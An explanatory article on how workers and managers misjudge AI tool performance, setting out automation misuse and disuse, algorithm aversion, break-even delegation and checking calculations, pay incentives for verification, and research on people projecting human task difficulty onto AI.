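# How wrong beliefs about AI performance cause productivity losses at work

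## What it means to misjudge an AI tool at work

AI tools at work are programs that draft, summarise, search, analyse or write code for an employee. Most now run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. Users decide which tasks to give a tool and how closely to check the results based on how well they believe it performs. Workers and managers often overestimate or underestimate that performance. The mistake reduces output when it changes a decision, for example when someone gives the tool a task it does badly or spends a long time on a task it would have finished in a minute. Psychologists and engineers studied the same mistake in pilots and factory operators decades before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

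A purchasing manager needs a one-page summary of a forty-page supply contract before a meeting. She pastes the contract into a chatbot and forwards the summary without checking it. The summary omits a clause that renews the contract for three years unless the buyer gives notice by Friday, and nobody gives notice. A colleague with a similar contract once saw a chatbot make up a delivery date, so he spends an hour writing his summary by hand. The chatbot would have produced one just as good, and he could have checked it in ten minutes. Someone will eventually discover the missing clause, but the colleague's lost time leaves no error to discover. This is one reason firms hear more about bad AI output than about work that AI could have done well but nobody gave it.

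### Three beliefs that can be wrong

Both managers acted on a belief about how often the tool summarizes contracts like theirs well. They also had a view of their own ability. Someone who thinks she never misses a clause will see little point in a tool that misses one in fifty. If she actually misses one in twenty, she is wrong about her own accuracy.

A tool can write an excellent summary and still save no time once the user has written the request, waited for the result, read it and corrected it. The perceived gain is the change in productivity that people report or expect from AI, while the measured gain is the change that researchers find by timing work or counting output. The two can differ a good deal.

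An error in any of these beliefs is enough to cause a bad decision. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), a chapter on how operators choose between a machine and manual control, attributes bad choices partly to wrong estimates of what each option is worth and, more basically, to operators not realising they have a choice. For example, an employee may not know that the company pays for a summarising tool.

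### Calibration and reliance

A belief about an AI tool is calibrated when it matches the tool's measured performance. If a manager thinks the tool gets 80% of contract summaries right, and it does, her belief is calibrated even if the tool gets today's summary wrong. Miscalibration is the gap between believed and measured performance.

Four terms describe how workers act on their beliefs about an AI tool. Delegation means handing the tool a task or a step of it, and verification is the effort a worker spends checking the output before using it. Over-reliance is delegating, or accepting output unchecked, when doing the task oneself or checking the output would have given a better result for the time and effort involved. Under-reliance is ignoring, over-checking or overriding a tool when relying on it would have given a better result for the time and effort involved.

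Both definitions compare what someone did with the best choice available at the time, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether they relied on the tool too much or too little. Suppose that out of every 100 contracts, the tool's summaries omit an important clause in 3, and the purchasing manager, reading at the end of a long day, misses one in 5. If she forwards one of the three faulty summaries, the outcome is bad, but reading the contract herself would have been slower and, on average, worse. Whether she should have checked the summary depends on how long a check takes, how many of the three omissions it would catch and how much a missed clause costs. Now suppose the tool omits a clause in 30 contracts out of 100 and she happens to forward a good summary. Nothing goes wrong, but she has probably still over-relied on the tool. An experiment that only counts how often people accept wrong AI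 answers therefore doesn't measure over-reliance. The experimenter also needs to know how well those people would have done alone, and how much time and effort it would have taken them.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people operate automated systems, called the same two errors misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which they linked to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. They attributed much of disuse, the neglect of automation, to false alarms, which occur because designers often forget how rare the fault they want to detect is.

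In a hypothetical example, one check in a thousand involves a fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the checks without one. Over a thousand checks, the operator hears about eleven alarms, ten of them false. The operator would be right to conclude that most alarms are false, but ignoring them may still be a mistake if checking an alarm takes little effort and a missed fault is ruinous. People can therefore under-rely on a tool even when their beliefs about it are correct. Parasuraman and Riley added a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it. In their account, abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

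Seven years later, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reviewed the research on what makes people rely on machines. It opens with cases of people trusting automation too much and too little. Pilots trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a machine and still lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

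Lee and See (2004) argue that trust should match a machine's ability, and that being right on average is not enough. In their terms, trust has functional specificity when it differs between a system's functions as the system's ability does, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in that ability over time. Suppose a tool succeeds on 95% of contract summaries and 65% of payment-schedule calculations, and a user gives it equal numbers of each. If she believes it succeeds about 80% of the time, she is right overall, but she will check the summaries too much and the calculations too little.

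### Aversion and appreciation

Later research examined whether people naturally tend to misjudge algorithms in one direction, and for a time the findings seemed contradictory. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) starts with the observation that drivers may stop using a satnav after it picks a slow route, but shrug it off when they pick one themselves.

In the first of five similar studies, 361 people played the part of a business-school admissions officer and forecast the class percentile that real past applicants had reached. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Participants were randomly assigned to see fifteen of the model's forecasts with the true results, fifteen of their own with the true results, both sets, or nothing. They then made ten more forecasts, with a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the truth, and had to choose in advance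 whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten. The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet people who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had just seen it outperform the human. The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was an anonymous stranger's forecasts, so wounded pride does not fully explain it.

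Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite. They measured how far people move towards advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from other participants. The experiment measured how far people moved toward the advice, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it outright. The average was 0.45 for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 for people who thought it came from other participants. At those averages, someone who first guessed 183 pounds would move to 174 with the algorithm's advice and to 177 with the participants' advice. When Logg and colleagues asked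 active researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, the researchers predicted that people would rely more on advice from other people.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants saw no track record, whereas participants in the earlier studies lost confidence in the model because they watched it err. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had no experience of the model chose it more often than they chose the human. People also discount almost any advice relative to their own opinion, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

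People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. The algorithm's advice of 163 pounds was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the true weight was 164 pounds. Yet the people who "appreciated" the algorithm counted its advice for less than half of their final estimate. They should have counted it for more than half, because averaging one's own guess equally with that of even a single random stranger is generally the accurate policy.

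Later work suggests that people choose between humans and machines based on beliefs about performance rather than a fixed taste for either. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data that other researchers had taken to show that patients always prefer a human. They found that patients preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equal records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it did better. *In Praise of Computation*, a set of preliminary findings from 2025, reports that people divided about equally between a human and an algorithm. Many shifted towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not.

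### Why generative AI is harder to judge

The admissions model did one job with a constant error rate, but a chatbot does dozens of jobs. In a Gallup poll from the second quarter of 2026, 51% of people who use AI at work said they use it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, and 39% for general help or problem-solving. Each of these uses covers many tasks with different success rates, so a user needs something like a separate belief about how well the AI does each task.

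People do not seem to form separate beliefs about how well an AI does each task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants work with one simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. They scripted the AI's answers to fix its accuracy on each task. Participants whose estimate of the AI's performance was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

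Participants also learned slowly, adjusting their estimates about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose a user estimates that a tool succeeds 80% of the time, and is as confident in that estimate as if she had seen it succeed on eight of ten tasks. She then sees it succeed on five of ten more. Her estimate should fall to 13 out of 20, or 65%, but if she adjusts it only half as far, it falls to 72.5%.

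Participants' beliefs about the AI influenced their choices more than their confidence in themselves did. They could only accept the AI's output or act independently, whereas ordinary office use involves more editing and asking again. Limiting the choice this way made the beliefs easier to measure cleanly but the task somewhat less realistic.

Learning what the tool can do is harder because its capability is uneven, often described as "jagged" in the literature. A model may do very well on one task and badly on another that looks much like it, so users who assume that AI struggles with the same tasks as people will misjudge where it does well. Errors are also difficult to see. Parasuraman and Riley counted the visibility of a machine's state among the factors that determine how well people monitor it, and a chatbot's prose reveals very little about its state. The summary without the renewal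 clause reads as smoothly as a complete one, so the manager has to open the contract to notice the omission, which is the work she hoped to avoid.

Developers replace the models underlying AI tools every few months, so a belief that was accurate last year may now be wrong. Someone who gave up on a weak model may keep underusing AI long after a better one replaces it. Workers can also overrate AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with AI. If the worker overrates the AI, a more capable system can reduce effort per project so much that total output falls over some range. If the worker underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly. The mathematical model shows that this effect is possible, but not how common it is.

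### How many people use AI at work

More than half of American employees now face these judgments at least occasionally. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%). Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* (2025) found that the share using AI at least a few times a year had risen from 21% to 40%, and that 8% used it daily.

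The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports, from a separate national survey of adults aged 18 to 64, that 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. It describes adoption as widespread but shallow. Fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. The highest share, 61.3%, is for reading documents to gather technical information, a task similar to the contract summary. Workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference between people who do similar work. Some light users may be under-relying, while others may have tasks or rules that make it sensible not to use AI. Adoption figures cannot separate the two groups.

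In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity and efficiency. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that people who use AI often report spending less time searching and writing, though for most of them the work takes as much mental effort as before. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the saving at 2.2% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, or about 53 minutes in a forty-hour week. These gains are all respondents' own estimates, and timing the work directly might give different results.

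## How a wrong belief becomes a cost when workers delegate and check

Many wrong beliefs about an AI tool cause no loss because they don't change any decision. A hypothetical example shows when they do cause one. An employee can do a task by hand in 60 minutes and always gets it right. Delegating it to an AI tool takes her 10 minutes. If the tool's answer is wrong and nobody notices, the harm is equivalent to losing 200 minutes of work. Checking the answer fully takes another 20 minutes and catches every error. If she finds one, she redoes the task by hand in 60 minutes.

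If the tool succeeds with probability p, the expected costs in minutes are:

- by hand: 60
- delegated and unchecked: 10 + 200(1 − p)
- delegated and checked: 30 + 60(1 − p)

A break-even success rate is the rate at which two ways of doing the task cost the same. Delegating and checking costs the same as working by hand when the tool's success rate, p, is 0.50, and the same as delegating without checking when p is about 0.86. So the employee should work by hand when p is below 0.50, delegate and check when it is between 0.50 and about 0.86, and delegate without checking when it is higher.

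She has to choose using the rate she believes, while the true rate determines what she pays. Four combinations give these results:

| Believed rate | True rate | What she does | Cost | Lowest possible cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | Delegates, skips the check | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | Works by hand | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | Delegates and checks | 33 | 20 | 13 |
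| 0.95 | 0.90 | Delegates, skips the check | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In the last row she overrates the tool but loses nothing, because skipping the check is the best choice at both 0.95 and 0.90. Much larger errors can also be harmless. If she believes 0.55 and the true value is 0.85, she is off by thirty points but still checks, as she should. Yet an error of only three points can make her skip a check she should have made, as when she believes 0.87 and the true value is 0.84.

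She loses only 2.4 minutes through that second mistake, because at 0.84 checking is barely worthwhile. Once a belief has crossed a break-even rate, the loss depends on how far the true rate is from that break-even rate, not on how far the belief is from the truth. If the true rate is 0.60, an employee who believes it is 0.87 and one who believes it is 0.99 both skip the check, and each loses 90 minutes.

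The break-even success rates depend on how much time an unnoticed error wastes. If it wastes 2,000 minutes instead of 200, skipping the check saves time only when the success rate is above about 0.99. An employee who believes the rate is 0.995 when it is 0.95 now uses 110 minutes where 33 was possible, although the same belief was harmless when errors wasted 200 minutes. The employee in the first row, who believed the rate was 0.90 when it was 0.60, now loses nothing, because the larger potential loss leads her to check anyway. If an unnoticed error wastes 100 minutes or less, checking is not the fastest option at any success rate.

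Workers also lose time when they misjudge their own speed. Suppose the employee thinks the task takes her 40 minutes by hand when it really takes 60. She will then believe that delegating the task and checking the result saves time only if the tool succeeds more than 75% of the time, when the true threshold is 50%. If she correctly believes that the tool succeeds 70% of the time, she will do the task by hand and spend 60 minutes, when delegating and checking would have taken 48 on average.

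### Break-even rates on professional tasks

OpenAI researchers did a similar calculation for real professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked experienced professionals to turn their own work into tasks for AI models, and other professionals compared the results with human work without knowing which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, the experts reported that doing the task by hand took 404 minutes on average, an estimate that may be too high or too low. Monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes for reviewing a model's attempt. For someone who tries the model once and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough, they calculated:

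expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time by hand

A model's win rate is how often graders rated its work above the expert's. The models took only a few minutes, so trying one first saves time when its win rate exceeds roughly 27% (109 ÷ 404). OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, won 12.5% of comparisons. It answered 327 times faster than the experts, but trying it first would have lengthened the average task by about an hour. GPT-5, released in 2025, won 39% and would have saved about 45 minutes.

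Retrying after a failure doesn't change the break-even rate, but it increases both the time saved above that rate and the time lost below it. An expert who kept asking GPT-4o until it produced something good enough would have taken more than twice as long as working by hand. With GPT-5, retrying in the same way would have made the work 1.39 times as fast as by hand, compared with 1.12 times for a single try.

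Newer models passed this break-even rate easily. *Management as AI superpower*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts 72% of the time, which would save about three hours on a seven-hour task. An employee who still judged AI by GPT-4o's 12.5% rate would do the task by hand and lose those three hours.

The formula understates the savings from delegating by assuming that the expert must redo every losing piece of work from scratch. Graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker than the human's. The formula also overstates the savings by leaving out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, a label that graders gave to about 3% of GPT-5's failures. An expert who misses one in review could lose far more than the time saved.

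### Partial checks and sudden switches

Real checks miss some errors, and people also fail at tasks they do by hand. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include both facts in a mathematical model. A worker chooses d, the probability of delegating a task, and s, the effort spent checking, each between 0 and 1. The probability that the task succeeds is:

p(d, s) = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

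Here p_w is the worker's own success rate, p_a is the AI's, and φ(s) is the share of AI errors that a check catches. The three terms cover the ways a task can succeed: the worker does it correctly, the AI does it correctly, or the AI fails and the worker notices and redoes it correctly. More checking effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before.

The expected cost is:

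cost(d, s) = d·[C_v(s) + C_a + (1 − p_a)·φ(s)·C_w] + (1 − d)·C_w

C_w is the cost of working by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI, and C_v(s) the cost of checking. The last term inside the square brackets is the cost of redoing tasks in which the worker found an error. The invented task fits these formulas if p_w is 1, C_w is 60, C_a is 10, and a full check costs 20 and catches every error.

The worker weighs success against cost when deciding how much to delegate. For any level of checking, the payoff rises or falls in a straight line as the worker delegates more, so the best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing. A tiny change in ability or belief can therefore switch the worker from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it.

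With the model's default values, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. Suppose that, for one worker, the effort of working by hand is equivalent to losing 1 unit. When her skill at checking rises just past a certain threshold, she switches from doing everything herself to delegating everything. She then spends about three-quarters of the maximum effort on checking, which catches only about 35% of the AI's errors. The switch lowers the value of her work to the employer from 7.2 to 7.0, even though she has become better at checking.

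The switch is less abrupt if delegating gets harder as a worker delegates more. When Huang and colleagues add this assumption, some workers delegate only part of their work. This seems closer to what happens in most offices, where people change their habits gradually.

Workers can also misjudge the AI. They choose based on how often they believe it succeeds, but their results depend on its true success rate of 65%. If they believe the rate is 70%, more of them delegate without checking, and AI makes output worse for a wider range of workers. If they believe it is 60%, more of them do the task by hand, which prevents some bad delegation but also gives up some of the gains.

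Even this five-point error can lead to a large loss when a different worker makes it. A worker who cannot spot AI errors at all, and whose cost of working by hand is again 1, gets a payoff of 3.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating. If she believes the AI succeeds 70% of the time, she expects 3.8 from delegating, so she delegates and loses 0.4. Her employer, which has more at stake in each success, loses 2.3.

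### Over-reliance without a wrong belief

People can also over-delegate when they know exactly how good the tool is. Suppose that in the invented task, the employee bears 50 of the 200 minutes lost to an unnoticed error and her employer bears the other 150. She knows that the tool succeeds only 60% of the time. She spends 30 minutes on average if she skips the check and 54 if she does it, so she skips it. The average total for the two of them is 90 minutes, the same as for the employee who wrongly believed the success rate was 90%. Someone who saw only the unchecked answers could not distinguish the two employees, but learning the true success rate would change only the mistaken one's behaviour.

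This is the main argument of *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In the model, a worker who cannot spot AI errors and whose cost of working by hand is 2 gets a payoff of 3.1 from delegating, compared with 2.5 from doing the task herself. But her employer gets 4.9 instead of 6.9 when she delegates. A wrong belief would help the employer here, because the worker would do the task herself if she thought the AI succeeded only 60% of the time. Lack of time can have the same effect as weak incentives, since a worker with no time to do the task by hand or check the AI's work properly may have to delegate it unchecked. Rewarding heavy AI use can also have this effect.

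Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. With AI, one clinician took about a third less time per case and matched the expert diagnosis on every condition in 15 of 38 cases (39.5%), compared with 17 of 38 (44.7%) without it. This looks like the trade of accuracy for speed that the model describes, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. They present the result as an illustration of the method and don't claim that it confirms the model.

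Pay alone can change how much people rely on an AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a simple rule for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A rational person accepts when:

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort cost ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose someone is right 80% of the time, the effort of answering costs them 1 penny, and a right answer is worth 10 pence more than a wrong one. They should accept the answers of any AI that is at least 70% accurate. Holstein and colleagues call accepting an answer over-reliance when the person would have been more accurate alone, but it is still the person's best choice once their effort is counted. It is over-reliance only from the point of view of someone who wants accurate answers and doesn't have to make the effort, such as an employer.

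They then tested different kinds of pay on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Everyone saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for a correct answer they had worked out themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for working out the answer when the AI's confidence was low. The first group accepted the AI's answer without trying the task 50.5% of the time, the second 13.0% and the third 19.9%. The AI was the same for all three groups, so these differences don't show what people believed about it.

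Accuracy was similar across the groups, at 64.3% in the first, 63.2% in the second and 65.3% in the third. Some people, especially in the second group, chose to solve a photograph themselves, then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The third group worked more slowly. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of photographs completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person in the third group and 16.3 in the first. The targeted bonus slightly raised average accuracy but probably reduced total output.

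Motivating employees to check AI output becomes harder as the AI improves. In the invented task, an employee has reason to check only if she personally stands to lose the equivalent of more than 60 + 20 ÷ (1 − p) minutes from an unnoticed error, where p is the tool's success rate. That threshold is about 200 minutes when the tool succeeds 86% of the time, 460 at 95% and 2,060 at 99%. It rises because she finds errors less often, so each one she catches must save her more to justify the checking.

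Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, build on work by Bastani and Cachon to prove a general result. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon's work implies that a firm might sensibly prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people attentive. Yin and colleagues propose planting a small number of known errors and paying workers who correct them. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the firm plants, even if the AI itself rarely fails. The scheme works only if workers cannot easily tell the planted errors from real ones.

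In Qi and Wang's model, the firm pays a running cost each time a worker uses AI on a project, so even a worker who judges the AI correctly takes on more projects, and spends less time on each, than the firm would like. A worker who somewhat underrates the AI spends more time on each project and may come closer to what the firm wants. Correcting that worker's belief could therefore reduce the firm's profit, even though more projects would succeed.

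### Do people respond to the stakes?

These calculations assume that people check more when mistakes have worse consequences. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice less often and answered more accurately when money depended on their answers.

In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented disease in X-rays of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. One group had a £1.50 bonus at stake and read that the disease was mild. The other had £4.50 at stake, had to be more accurate to keep it all, and read that the disease was life-threatening. The high-stakes group spent longer on diagnoses with the AI but followed the AI's wrong advice more often.

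Johnson suggests that people who could not confirm their own judgment deferred to the AI under pressure. In the invented task, 20 minutes of checking finds every error, but if extra time finds few errors, higher stakes may only make people slower. But the experiment was small, and the typical participant in each group gave the task the top rating for importance, so the difference in stakes may not have felt large.

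### Relying too much or on the wrong answers

An employee who accepts the right number of AI answers can still accept the wrong ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure the two problems separately. For cases where a person's own answer differs from the AI's, they calculate the best score anyone could get by choosing between the two. Then they calculate the best score possible for someone who accepts the AI's answer exactly as often as the person did. The gap between those two scores is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting too many or too few answers. The gap between the second score and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

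Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. Someone who always follows the AI scores 60, and someone who follows it only when it is right scores 100. The person follows it 70 times and scores 66. Someone who also followed it 70 times, but on the best possible choice of questions, would score 90. The person therefore loses 10 points by following the AI too often and 24 by following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 40-point gap between always following the AI and following it only when it is right, which gives a reliance loss of 0.25 and a discrimination loss of 0.60.

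The method was applied to earlier experiments, including one in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it. Always following the AI would have beaten almost everything the participants did, and even perfect judgment about when to overrule it would have added little.

Another experiment used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and an AI about as accurate as the participants. The original researchers suspected that people had relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed this, but found that over-reliance reduced people's performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong answers, because participants lacked a way to tell which ones to doubt. Making them more sceptical of the AI in general would therefore have helped them little.

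## Why users misjudge which tasks an AI tool can do

Employees deciding which tasks to give an AI tool rarely know how often it succeeds at those tasks. They guess from how hard each task would be for a person, from the tool's reputation, and from how convincing its answers look.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

People assume that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI, which *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) calls human projection. For example, ChatGPT passed a Wharton MBA course in operations management but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A person who couldn't count letters would be very unlikely to pass the course, so anyone who judged ChatGPT as they would a person would have been wrong about one of the two tasks.

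They begin with what they call the ability model, which describes how people judge other people. In this model, everyone has a single level of ability in a subject, and every task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of school tests score pupils on much the same assumptions.

In the ability model, solving a hard task is better evidence of high ability than solving an easy one. Suppose a strong pupil solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80% and 15%. The strong pupil is four times as likely as the weak one to solve a hard problem, but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one. Failure is better evidence of low ability when the task is easy, because the weak pupil is four times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but only about twice as likely to fail a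 hard one.

All this is sensible when the pupil is a person. The mistake comes when someone uses human difficulty to judge an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux describe how hard a person thinks a task is for the AI as a weighted average:

perceived AI difficulty = w × human difficulty + (1 − w) × true AI difficulty

The weight w is the strength of projection, from 0 for a user who ignores how hard a task is for humans to 1 for a user who considers nothing else. Relying on human difficulty, which users know well, makes more sense the vaguer their idea of where the AI fails.

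To measure projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people doesn't predict how well an AI will do. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international maths test for schools, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and defined each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed roughly a fifth of them whether people found them easy or hard.

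Researchers paid 911 people for accurate predictions of whether ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others for predictions about a randomly chosen person. For each extra point of difficulty, the predicted chance of success fell by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, but its actual success rate hardly changed with difficulty.

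Their average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, which is almost exactly right. But they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, so they lacked what Lee and See call functional specificity. A survey that asked only how good ChatGPT was at maths would have missed these errors.

The slope for ChatGPT is gentler partly because participants thought ChatGPT was better at maths than people are, and a strong pupil's success rate falls more slowly as problems get harder. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of predictors with the highest opinion of the human test-takers, the slope for people was 0.35, close to the 0.32 for ChatGPT. The gentler slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people project only about half of human difficulty onto an AI.

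Participants also revised their estimates after a single result in the way the ability model implies. They estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and then estimated again. For each extra 10 points of difficulty in the problem they saw, their estimates rose about 1.6 points more after a success and fell about 0.8 points less after a failure. Difficulty was unrelated to ChatGPT's success, so it should not have affected how much they revised their estimates.

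ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and current models would probably solve nearly all of these problems. If people still expected AI to do worse on harder problems, they would now be about right on the easy ones but far too pessimistic about the hard ones, so they would keep doing by hand the work that takes them longest.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another over a much wider range of subjects. They collected 19,000 examples of these generalisations across 79 tasks from two standard sets of test questions. The generalisations were consistent enough for software to predict. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people generalised from maths to physics but not from maths to literature. This fits the ability model if people believe that skill in maths and skill in physics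 tend to go together.

Vafa and colleagues also found that a more capable model, such as GPT-4 (released in 2023), can do worse than a less capable one on the questions people choose to give it, especially when mistakes have serious consequences. Suppose an employee has a weak model that gets 60% of her questions right. It makes obvious mistakes, so she trusts it only with simple look-ups, where it is right 97% of the time. Her company then replaces it with a model that gets 90% of her questions right. She sees the new model answer a difficult legal question and starts giving it everything, so the error rate on the work she delegates rises from 3% to 10%. Newer models make fewer errors, but the same thing can happen with any model whose successes lead people to use it on tasks where it fails.

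### Why users choose all or nothing

Projection also affects how people divide work with a tool over the long run. Suppose an AI does better than a firm's staff on hard tasks and worse on easy ones. The firm should use the AI only for the hard tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux show that a manager who completely projects human difficulty onto the AI will never settle on this arrangement.

The manager tries the AI on the hard tasks and sees it outperform the staff, so he concludes that it has more ability than they do. In the ability model, more ability means better results on every task, so he gives it the easy tasks too. Its results there are disappointing, but he has to explain all its results with a single number, its ability. He keeps giving the AI all the work if the number that fits best is above the staff's ability, and gives it none if the number is below. Once he stops using the AI, he no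 longer sees results that could change his mind, so he can go on refusing it indefinitely, however good it is. If the AI improves over time, projection first delays its adoption and then leads managers to use it even for tasks that people still do better.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of maths problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants first assigned 60 problems, half from each set, to either a person or the AI, and after each one they saw whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should do ten more problems from each set. The expected numbers of correct answers are:

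| Decision | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems only | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 1.2 |
| People for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| AI for easy problems only | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 5.5 |

Using the AI for everything loses about 8% of the best possible result, and never using it loses about 30%. Never using it loses more because the AI is 43 points better than people on the hard problems and only 12 points worse on the easy ones. With a weaker AI, using it for everything could easily be the worse choice.

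For some participants, the AI was named "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For others, it was an unnamed "black box". At the end, 34% of the 59 people who worked with Morgan gave it all the problems, compared with 15% of the 58 who worked with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best split, compared with 73% in the black box group. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that making an AI seem human strengthens projection.

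The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which alone could have made them less willing to give it everything. The difference remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for those expectations. Their first run of the experiment, with 309 people, raises a more serious doubt. Fewer participants gave the black box everything in that run too, but no more of them chose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many hadn't realised which set was harder for people, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" and ran the experiment again. The evidence that a plainer presentation improves decisions therefore comes from the 117 people in the second run.

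Over half of the participants chose the best split even with Morgan, so complete projection is an extreme case. They had also just seen 60 results in a row, each marked as a success or a failure. Few employees get feedback that quickly or clearly.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with a real product, a chatbot called Dewey on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the one a parent asks and displays its answer, which the site's staff have checked. When the match is wrong, the parent gets good advice about something else. Someone who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install it, or on brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a human adviser could conceivably mistake the question for one about installation, while hardly any would mistake it for one about baby food.

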